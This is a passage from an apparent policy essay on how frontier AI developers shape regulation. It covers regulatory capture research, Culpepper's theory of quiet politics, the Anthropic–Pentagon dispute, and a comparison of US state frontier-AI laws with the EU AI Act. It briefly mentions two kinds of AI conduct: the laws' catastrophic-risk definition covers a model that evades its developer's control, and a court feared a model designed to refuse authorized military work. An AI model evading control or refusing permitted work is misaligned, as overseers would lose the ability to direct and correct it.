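Amodei argues that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that the effects of a new technology can be hard to foresee while they are still easy to manage. Khan agrees that most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Testing a frontier model requires access to the model, the latest methods and the developers' own talent, and the government currently has none of these. But it has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers. Khan thinks designing tests with the companies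 would be a quick way to combine these resources, but not a necessary one, because the government could acquire what it lacks and test the models on its own.

Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason for regulators to consult them, but not to let them decide. Khan wants the public body to publish its test methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep control of the final text. Hassabis's standards body would at first write its tests in consultation with developers and later create its own secret tests. Secrecy is important because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. AI executives made a similar offer at the G7 summit in June, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to the process.

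Developers' knowledge has limits too. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but in some cases it could not tell whether its own models had reached one. A rule based on those thresholds would have been just as hard to apply, even if officials had consulted the company closely.

### Whether a leader can also lower the standard

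If a company's example can raise the industry's standard, it can presumably lower it too. Lowering it may even be easier, because weaker safeguards cost less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If other developers follow its example as readily as the race to the top requires, they should have weakened their own frameworks soon afterward.

OpenAI does not seem to have done so. In May it said its Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Lehane wrote in September that the framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and OpenAI says it did pause that month. Axios reported a wider retreat in July, which points the other way, though Anthropic's example may not have caused it. OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, by allowing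 itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

So there is little sign that Anthropic led its closest rival, OpenAI, to weaken its safety commitments. This is also a problem for supporters of the race to the top, because if OpenAI ignored Anthropic's example in 2026, it may not have been following it in 2023 either.

Once a precaution is law, a leading developer should not be able to drop it at will. But current laws require only a minimum. Anthropic dropped its promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI now divides its policies in much the same way, keeping practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Most of the promises that set a careful developer apart are not required by any law, so the developer can withdraw them.

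OpenAI's June paper proposes adding an annual independent audit, but Khan notes that the auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a company that weakened its framework would also face an easier audit. Amodei's proposed regulator would make it harder for a company to weaken the checks it faces on the four dangers the regulator covers, because the regulator could block a release for failing a standard the developer had not set.

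## The view that developers capture the rules meant for them

Amodei proposes a regulator that could block releases, but it would help only if it stayed independent of the companies it regulates. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually ends up serving the industry, and Dickinson repeats his argument as a warning about AI.

The usual explanation is that a company has more reason to fight over a rule than any one member of the public does. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 a year and earns one company $200 million. The public loses $300 million, which is more than the company gains, so the rule is a bad one. But hardly anyone will take a day to fight over $3, while the company could spend $50 million on lobbyists and still come out well ahead. Dickinson adds that lawmakers depend on the largest technology companies for technical advice, so even officials who distrust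 a company may adopt its description of the problem.

In Stigler's best-known version of the argument, companies welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because they keep new competitors out. Later scholars widened the term "capture" to include companies that weaken rules or prevent them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that most people who write about capture in AI still mean Stigler's version.

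Critics of AI companies use "capture" for two nearly opposite complaints. Some say that developers weaken the rules, while others say that developers welcome costly rules to entrench themselves, because smaller companies and makers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, could not afford to comply. The evidence for the two complaints is quite different.

### Evidence that developers weaken rules

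Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, compiled a detailed catalogue of the industry's tactics. A group of seven experts met weekly over 10 months to discuss news reports, and the team also drew on research about the tobacco, oil and drug industries. The result was a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
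- conflicting involvement, such as officials taking jobs at companies they used to oversee
- market influence, such as dominant firms setting standards for everyone
- elusion of law, such as ignoring existing rules or misreading them on purpose
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as paying for research or playing down risks

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection the experts had compiled, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and elusion of law. About half the articles also contained a narrative that justified the industry's conduct. The most frequent narrative was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles),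 followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an AI race.

Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show whether any of these tactics changed a rule. This is in tension with their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The counts are also quite sensitive to who labeled the articles and which articles were included. Two people labeled each article, and before comparing notes they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports.

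Many of the instances would not count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard either. A company that breaks a privacy law, for example, has evaded a rule without changing it. The catalogue is most useful as a list of things to look for. It shows that companies act in ways that could influence regulation, but gives much less evidence of whether they succeed.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

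| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers whom officials listen to | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing only helpful ones | 9 |
| Status: officials deferring to famous executives and technical experts | 7 |
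| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload: swamping officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The experts were much less worried about companies overwhelming officials than about companies deciding what officials discuss, which fits what Tran and colleagues found in public comments. The experts described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or that officials had to choose between safety and innovation. Some also feared that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation, which supporters of the race to the top would consider a success.

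Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Yet most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against calling it captured too early. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty, which makes capture harder to identify. A policy that sacrifices one goal for another may look like capture to some people and a sensible compromise to others.

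The fight over SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is better evidence of what companies wanted. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the bill as a narrow one that would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest companies, and only for their most advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry fought it anyway. Their opposition is hard to explain as a plan to burden small rivals, since the bill targeted the largest companies. Some opponents may have sincerely thought the bill was badly written, but they were still resisting regulation. The veto alone doesn't show that their opposition caused it.

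### Using safety work to argue for delay

Companies can also weaken rules by pointing to their own safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that the designers of file-sharing programs like KaZaA responded to copyright law by writing software that was hard for the law to reach. Wu called this avoidance, and contrasted it with lobbying, which changes the law itself. Yew and Judge think protective technologies can be used both to avoid the law and to change it.

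Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertising with purchases in shops by comparing encrypted records, so neither company saw the other's raw data. This gave customers some protection, but it also supported the argument that the companies weren't handling identifiable personal data, which is what many privacy laws regulate. In 2021 Google told the EU that such techniques would make it impossible for some AI systems to meet a proposed requirement about datasets.

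The argument about changing the law concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. In their safety frameworks, developers describe these tests as rigorous, because the public has to trust that the company will notice when a model reaches a threshold. When legislators propose binding rules, the same developers say that the science of testing is still young. Writing about SB 1047 in 2024, for example, Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then pay for research to improve the tests, the research makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific, and legislators can postpone binding rules. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching wildfire has nothing left to burn.

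Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques don't work. The two descriptions of testing can also both be true, because a company can reasonably rely on a rough test in a policy it can correct next month and still not want legislators to write that test into a statute. If developers were only using the immaturity of testing as an excuse, we would expect them to keep using it indefinitely, but by June 2026 Amodei was asking for binding rules.

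Another common argument for delay is that other countries will get ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country will be more secure if it removes safety oversight and wins the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri thinks this belief is mistaken because a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it. Developers often repeat the argument, but many officials worry about China for their own reasons. When a politician opposes a bill on these grounds, the politician may have persuaded the companies that the argument is a good one to use, rather than the reverse.

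### Rules that keep smaller rivals out

The complaint about entrenchment became common in AI in 2023. That May, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued soon afterward that some AI executives stood to profit from such rules, which would protect a few approved companies from startups and open models. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, made similar arguments to the British parliament and announced that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said the company was mainly responsible for state regulation that was hurting startups.

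These critics have interests too. Venture capital firms invest in startups that strict rules might burden, and Wei and colleagues name Andreessen Horowitz among those whose accusations of capture seem self-serving. These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, but they don't make the claims wrong.

The concern has also spread beyond investors. By July 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

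Dickinson gives the most developed version of the argument, which is that large companies offer their internal practices to regulators as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different technology will struggle to copy them. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy real estate developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. According to Dickinson, industry groups then lobbied to shape the law instead of trying to block it. They obtained vague definitions and exceptions, while compliance costs fell more heavily on small firms. In its own assessment, the state also expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

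This example supports the complaint about weakening at least as well as the one about entrenchment. The industry didn't ask for the law, and Dickinson mostly describes companies softening it. Small firms may have suffered because paperwork is expensive, whether or not anyone intended it. Dickinson accepts that the law gave users more rights and that nobody necessarily acted in bad faith. He prefers to leave most problems with new technology to general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts, which courts can apply to any company. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

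Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also distrusts a single government regulator, partly because its staff would struggle not to defer to the companies' expertise. But he writes that technology companies have rarely asked for rules to protect them from competitors. He worries more that industries threatened by AI, such as law, health care and education, could press a central regulator to make AI less useful, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review its work.

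Ball's solution is to let several private bodies compete to certify developers, under government supervision. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits over what their users do. He builds on a proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), written while Anthropic's Jack Clark still worked at OpenAI.

Competition between regulators would make it harder for a large company to control the only way into the market. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Yew and Judge mention the credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to please the banks that paid them to rate their bonds. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the scheme depends on them, because without them a plan to prevent entrenchment could weaken the rules.

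### What the companies reply

Developers answer the complaint about entrenchment by pointing to exemptions. Altman told the senators in 2023 that regulation shouldn't slow down smaller companies or open-source work. Amodei replied to Sacks within days that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The three proposals of summer 2026 likewise apply only to the most powerful models.

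An exemption of this size greatly reduces the burden on small developers. Suppose that complying with a law costs any developer $20 million a year. That is half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, so without an exemption the law would be a serious barrier to new companies. If developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the startup pays nothing, and a company that has just crossed the threshold pays 4% of its revenue. That is still 40 times the largest company's share, but it's unlikely to put anyone out of business.

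One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed similarly said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Another thought that developers had no use for such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. That argument was fair in early 2024 but no longer holds.

Amodei's point about customers is weaker. Anthropic earns revenue from startups that build products on Claude, but not from those that train competing models. It could want its customers to prosper and still welcome a law that discouraged startups from competing with it.

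Exemptions may also shrink over time. Ball warns that a fixed technical threshold that covers only the frontier today will cover many smaller developers later, as the frontier advances. An exemption based on revenue doesn't help a large company that releases open models. If a law required developers to watch for dangerous requests and block them, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but one that lets people download its model usually couldn't, and users can often remove its built-in protections. Such a law could push open models off the market even if it never mentioned them. There may be good safety reasons for it, but critics have the strongest grounds to worry about entrenchment in cases like this.

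Developers accused of weakening rules mostly reply that they oppose bad rules and support better ones. The weak draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 makes this reply less convincing.

### Telling the two complaints apart

If we count both opposing and supporting a bill as capture, nothing a developer does could show that it is innocent. To avoid this, we need to ask what a developer with a particular motive would do about a particular provision.

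| Provision | Developer that wants weak rules | Developer that wants to shut out rivals | Developer that wants safer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly licenses for every developer | Opposes | Supports | Supports only if small developers' models are dangerous too |
| Exemption for small companies | Has little reason to object | Opposes | Accepts if small companies' models are less dangerous |
| Costly duties for the largest developers only | Opposes | Opposes, unless its large rivals would suffer more | Supports if the duties work |
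| Duty to do what the company does already | Accepts, to avoid something stricter | Supports if rivals don't do it yet | Supports as a minimum |

We can't learn much from the last row, because all three developers might back the same bill. Much of SB 53 falls in that row, since it requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that most of them already had. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is equally consistent with that motive and with a sincere interest in safety.

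The third row is more informative. Companies that fought SB 1047 behaved like developers that want weak rules. Amodei called for an agency that could block Anthropic's own releases, as we would expect from a developer that wants safer AI, though a proposal places little burden on the company until Congress acts on it.

The best evidence of entrenchment would be a developer quietly trying to remove an exemption for small companies. None of the critics discussed here documents such a case, but they might not know about one, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Researchers could also check whether fewer companies train advanced models after a law takes effect, but there are so few such companies that one or two leaving for other reasons would make the comparison unreliable.

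A developer may also support regulation of itself because it expects to benefit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of two companies, one that creates a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. With a suitable standard for both, the final product can be safer and perform better than without regulation, because each company can rely on the other to do its part. So a developer could ask for rules out of self-interest without harming rivals or the public.

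In the same model, a weak standard that applies only to the company adapting the system can make the product less safe than no standard. This is a good reason to watch for developers who want the law to regulate the businesses that use their models but not the developers themselves. Some of the experts in the 2024 interviews said they feared this outcome.

Finally, a company can ask for weak rules for itself and strict ones for its rivals. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, "state-controlled" and, according to Dickinson's summary, recommended that the government ban its models. OpenAI also asked for relief from the many AI bills that US states were considering. It may have been sincere about the security risk, but it was asking the government to restrict a competitor while freeing OpenAI from regulation.

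## The view that developers' influence is limited

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI bills but did not get it, and California, New York and Illinois later passed laws on frontier AI. People who think developers' influence is limited consider this normal. Developers constantly try to shape their environment, but so do officials, voters and other companies, many of whom want something different.

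### Who pushes back

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1952 that a powerful company tends to meet "countervailing power" from its suppliers and customers. Frontier developers face similar pressure from governments, which write the laws developers must follow and are also important customers. Ball also expects industries that AI threatens, such as law and health care, to press for limits on it.

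Developers also work against each other, so talking about what "the industry" wants is often misleading. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether a regulator should be able to block releases, and about whether OpenAI's proposed limits on training would work. Governments can exploit such divisions. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) gives the example of Britain's large banks after the financial crisis. Once it was clear that the government would impose harsh structural reforms, the banks stopped defending their common interests, and each fought the changes that threatened its own business.

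Research on other industries gives this view some support. An article in American Affairs describes Mark A. Smith's study of well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. *When and why does business lose*, which covers 1,043 companies, citizen groups and other organizations, makes a similar argument about the EU. Most laws that the European Commission proposes eventually pass, so business often ends up worse off and can at best limit its losses.

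But limiting losses can take a lot of influence. Suppose a proposed law would cost an industry $10 billion a year, and lobbying reduces this to $6 billion. The industry is $6 billion worse off than with no law, but $4 billion better off than under the original proposal. Similarly, California's SB 53 gave large developers new duties, but milder ones than the bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Whether developers won or lost depends on whether we compare SB 53 with no law or with the vetoed bill.

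### Quiet and noisy politics

Developers' opponents are stronger on some questions than on others. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper 2011, last chapter). Salience is how much attention the public pays to a political question. *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the book in which he makes this argument, examines how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which someone buys a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters follow this subject, and organized managers largely got to make the rules. Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which voters do care about.

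Voters can punish politicians only for decisions they notice, so on an obscure question a politician gains little by opposing business. The politician may also badly need business's advice, because few other people understand the subject. Culpepper thinks politicians' deference to business and companies' greater capacity to lobby matter more than campaign donations.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 people would change their vote over a bill if they heard about it, and that the industry's help would gain a politician 10,000 votes. If 1% of those people hear about the bill, siding with the industry loses the politician 2,000 votes, so the politician sides with the industry. If 10% hear about it, the loss is 20,000 votes, and the politician sides with the public. The switch comes at 5%, even though the industry has just as much money and expertise as before.

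Culpepper's theory is a compromise between two others. Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue that voters decide economic policy and that business is weak. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue that concentrated wealth becomes political power, which makes the wealthy richer. Culpepper agrees that voters can defeat business, but thinks they have time to follow only a few issues.

Business can still win when an issue has the public's attention. Swiss voters rejected business's position on executive pay and immigration, but sided with business against an inheritance tax. Business associations united against the tax and persuaded much of the press that it would kill small and medium-sized firms.

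### What the theory predicts for AI

Few voters choose a candidate because of how a bill defines a "frontier model", how a laboratory tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, or which safety experiments a company publishes. Answering these questions also takes expertise that developers have and most officials lack. So the theory predicts that developers will strongly influence legal definitions, technical standards and research norms.

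It predicts that developers have much less influence over elections and where data centers are built. Residents notice when a data center is being built nearby, and voters rejected them in nearly every local ballot measure in November 2026. Other decisions about compute are harder to classify. Chip contracts attract little public attention, but chip export rules involve national security, on which officials have strong views.

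Developers' influence depends heavily on whether they agree with each other. Culpepper notes that committees of experts tend to favor business on obscure questions, except where businesses disagree. Developers will probably get the definition they want if they all want the same one. But if Anthropic wants one definition and Meta another, at least one developer will lose, even if few voters are paying attention.

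Influence based on expertise also lasts only as long as politicians respect experts, and Culpepper thinks populist politicians have weakened that respect. Obscure subjects can suddenly attract public attention. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, mentions accounting firms' conflicts of interest, a dull subject that became prominent. A serious accident could make AI testing standards prominent in the same way.

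### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest case of a government overriding a frontier developer is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The best account of how the dispute began is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts.

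US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The agreement barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

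In fall 2025 the department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses", because it did not want a supplier to have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated Anthropic as both essential and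 a danger to national security.

Amodei refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo that later leaked.

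The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic.

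In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At a hearing in May, the same two judges had suggested that distrust of a supplier, combined with the unpredictability of AI, could be enough to justify the supply chain risk label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). So the courts disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it treats an uncooperative supplier as a security threat.

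On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably grant it. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. Lin's ruling could not have prevented this, because it left the department free to choose its own supplier.

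Anthropic could therefore decide what it would sell, but not how the military would use AI. Resource dependence theory explains this well, since the department could turn to three of Anthropic's rivals. If all three had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere would have been much weaker, although he could still have tried the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic got some help from the rest of the industry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from several technology trade associations and from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. But their support didn't stop rival companies from taking over the work.

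The dispute is better evidence for countervailing power than for Culpepper's theory. It drew a lot of public attention, but there is little sign that voters' opinions decided the outcome. The president and a cabinet secretary decided it, largely because the government was the customer.

The example also shouldn't reassure people who worry about AI safety, because it shows that other organizations may remove a precaution, rather than add one, when they limit a developer's influence. The government wanted fewer restrictions on how it used AI, and one court found that the government broke the law by retaliating against the company that refused.

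### What visible defeats can hide

Critics of the developers can accept these defeats and still argue that developers usually get what they want. Journalists write much more about lawsuits and elections than about definitions and test procedures, so the defeats are easier to see than the successes. Suppose developers win 18 of 20 disputes over definitions and test procedures but only 1 of 5 lawsuits and elections, or 19 of 25 overall. If the press covers all five lawsuits and elections but only two of the other disputes, both of them wins, readers will see 3 wins out of 7 and conclude that developers usually lose. The disputes that get less coverage may also matter more, since a narrow definition can exempt a company from a law.

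A company that loses a public fight over a popular law can also regain influence when officials work out the details, a stage voters rarely follow. The EU study argues that business can still defend its interests when an issue involves few lobbyists and officials and little controversy. Business may even benefit from an apparent failure. The review of Culpepper's book describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that was a success from the corporate elite's point of view, because it helped them shape the agenda and keep their freedom of action.

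Anthropic's relations with the government were also better in private than in public. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) noted, however, that the administration did not entirely agree about the company. Anthropic kept some access to the government, but that doesn't show that it influenced any policy.

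This is a strong reply to the claim that developers have little influence over anything, but a weak objection to Culpepper, who expects business to succeed on questions that get little public attention. Critics also need to identify decisions of that kind and show that developers affected them.

### What would count against this view

Culpepper's theory is easy to confirm unfairly by calling every defeat noisy and every success quiet. To avoid this, researchers should measure public attention, for example through polls or news coverage, before they look at who won. The following results would count against his theory.

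| Area | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definitions | Strong influence | Legislators often reject wording that the leading developers all want, although few voters are watching |
| Technical standards | Strong influence | Standards bodies adopt costly tests that the developers jointly oppose |
| Research norms | Strong influence | Outside scientists and regulators settle what counts as good evidence, over developers' objections |
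| Compute | Weak influence on where data centers go, stronger influence on less visible supply decisions | Developers regularly get data centers approved despite strong local opposition, or fail to influence supply decisions that few people follow |
| Public opinion and elections | Weak influence | Developers' spending changes the results of races in which voters care about AI |

If developers fail to shape definitions, standards and research norms, they are even weaker than Culpepper's theory implies. If they succeed in elections and in fights over data centers, they are stronger than it implies, and public attention is a poor defense against them.

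## Who decides which companies and harms the law covers?

Legal definitions are a good first test of Culpepper's theory because few voters read them. The definition of catastrophic risk, for example, determines which dangers companies must plan for and which accidents they must report. A legislature can therefore weaken a bill substantially by narrowing this definition, even if it keeps every duty in the bill.

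### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that SB 315's duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

The table's figures come from the legal texts. The state texts are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

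| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, though regulators can add other models |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties begin | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue threshold |
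| Harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California | Same as California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
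| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The computing threshold is measured in the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the EU's is ten times lower than the states'. The EU also sets no minimum number of deaths, which gives its regulators more discretion and leaves developers less certain about which harms count.

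The three states define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and a large number of casualties is not enough to meet the definition. The harm must also come from a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- evades the control of its developer or user
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it

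All three laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model would fall outside the definition no matter how many people it killed.

The fines differ even more than the thresholds do. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU's is $600 million.

### Three invented developers

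Suppose three companies offer their models in all these places. Alder is a very large company. Birch is a startup that has spent $150 million of its investors' money on computing power but has few customers yet. Cedar has many customers and spends unusually little to train its models.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
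| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $3 billion |
| California | All duties | Basic duties | No duties |
| New York | All duties | Basic duties | No duties |
| Illinois | All duties, including audits from 2028 | Basic duties | No duties |
| EU | Duties for models with systemic risk | Duties for models with systemic risk | Duties for models with systemic risk |

Birch must publish a short report with each model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But the fines for breaking these rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so no state could fine Birch under these laws if it hid an incident. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would also be exempt from the fines.

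The state laws don't cover Cedar at all, but they could soon, because they count later stages of training as well as the first. If Cedar used another 4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, its total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and it would have the same duties as Alder. Its model might be just as dangerous before that point, since better methods let companies get the same abilities from less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

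Birch would have had far more duties under earlier versions of the laws. One draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, had no revenue threshold. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

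### What developers asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and supported SB 53, compiled developers' positions up to July 2025, mostly from news reports and published letters.

| Developer | EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | California's SB 1047, 2024 | A national law overriding state AI laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed |
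| Google DeepMind | Opposed classing general-purpose models as "high-risk" | Opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed strict duties and wanted exemptions for open models | Opposed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Wanted strict duties only for models adapted to particular uses | Opposed | Supported |
| xAI | None found | Elon Musk supported it | None found |

The companies got part of what they wanted in Europe. The final AI Act does not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but it does put duties directly on their developers, which OpenAI and Google had tried to avoid.

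Positions also changed. In 2024 OpenAI objected to SB 1047's requirements for outside evaluation and incident reports. Two years later, the Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits and incident reports. OpenAI may have become more worried about the risks, or it may have found the Illinois bill easier to accept because it didn't ban any releases.

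### From SB 1047 to SB 53

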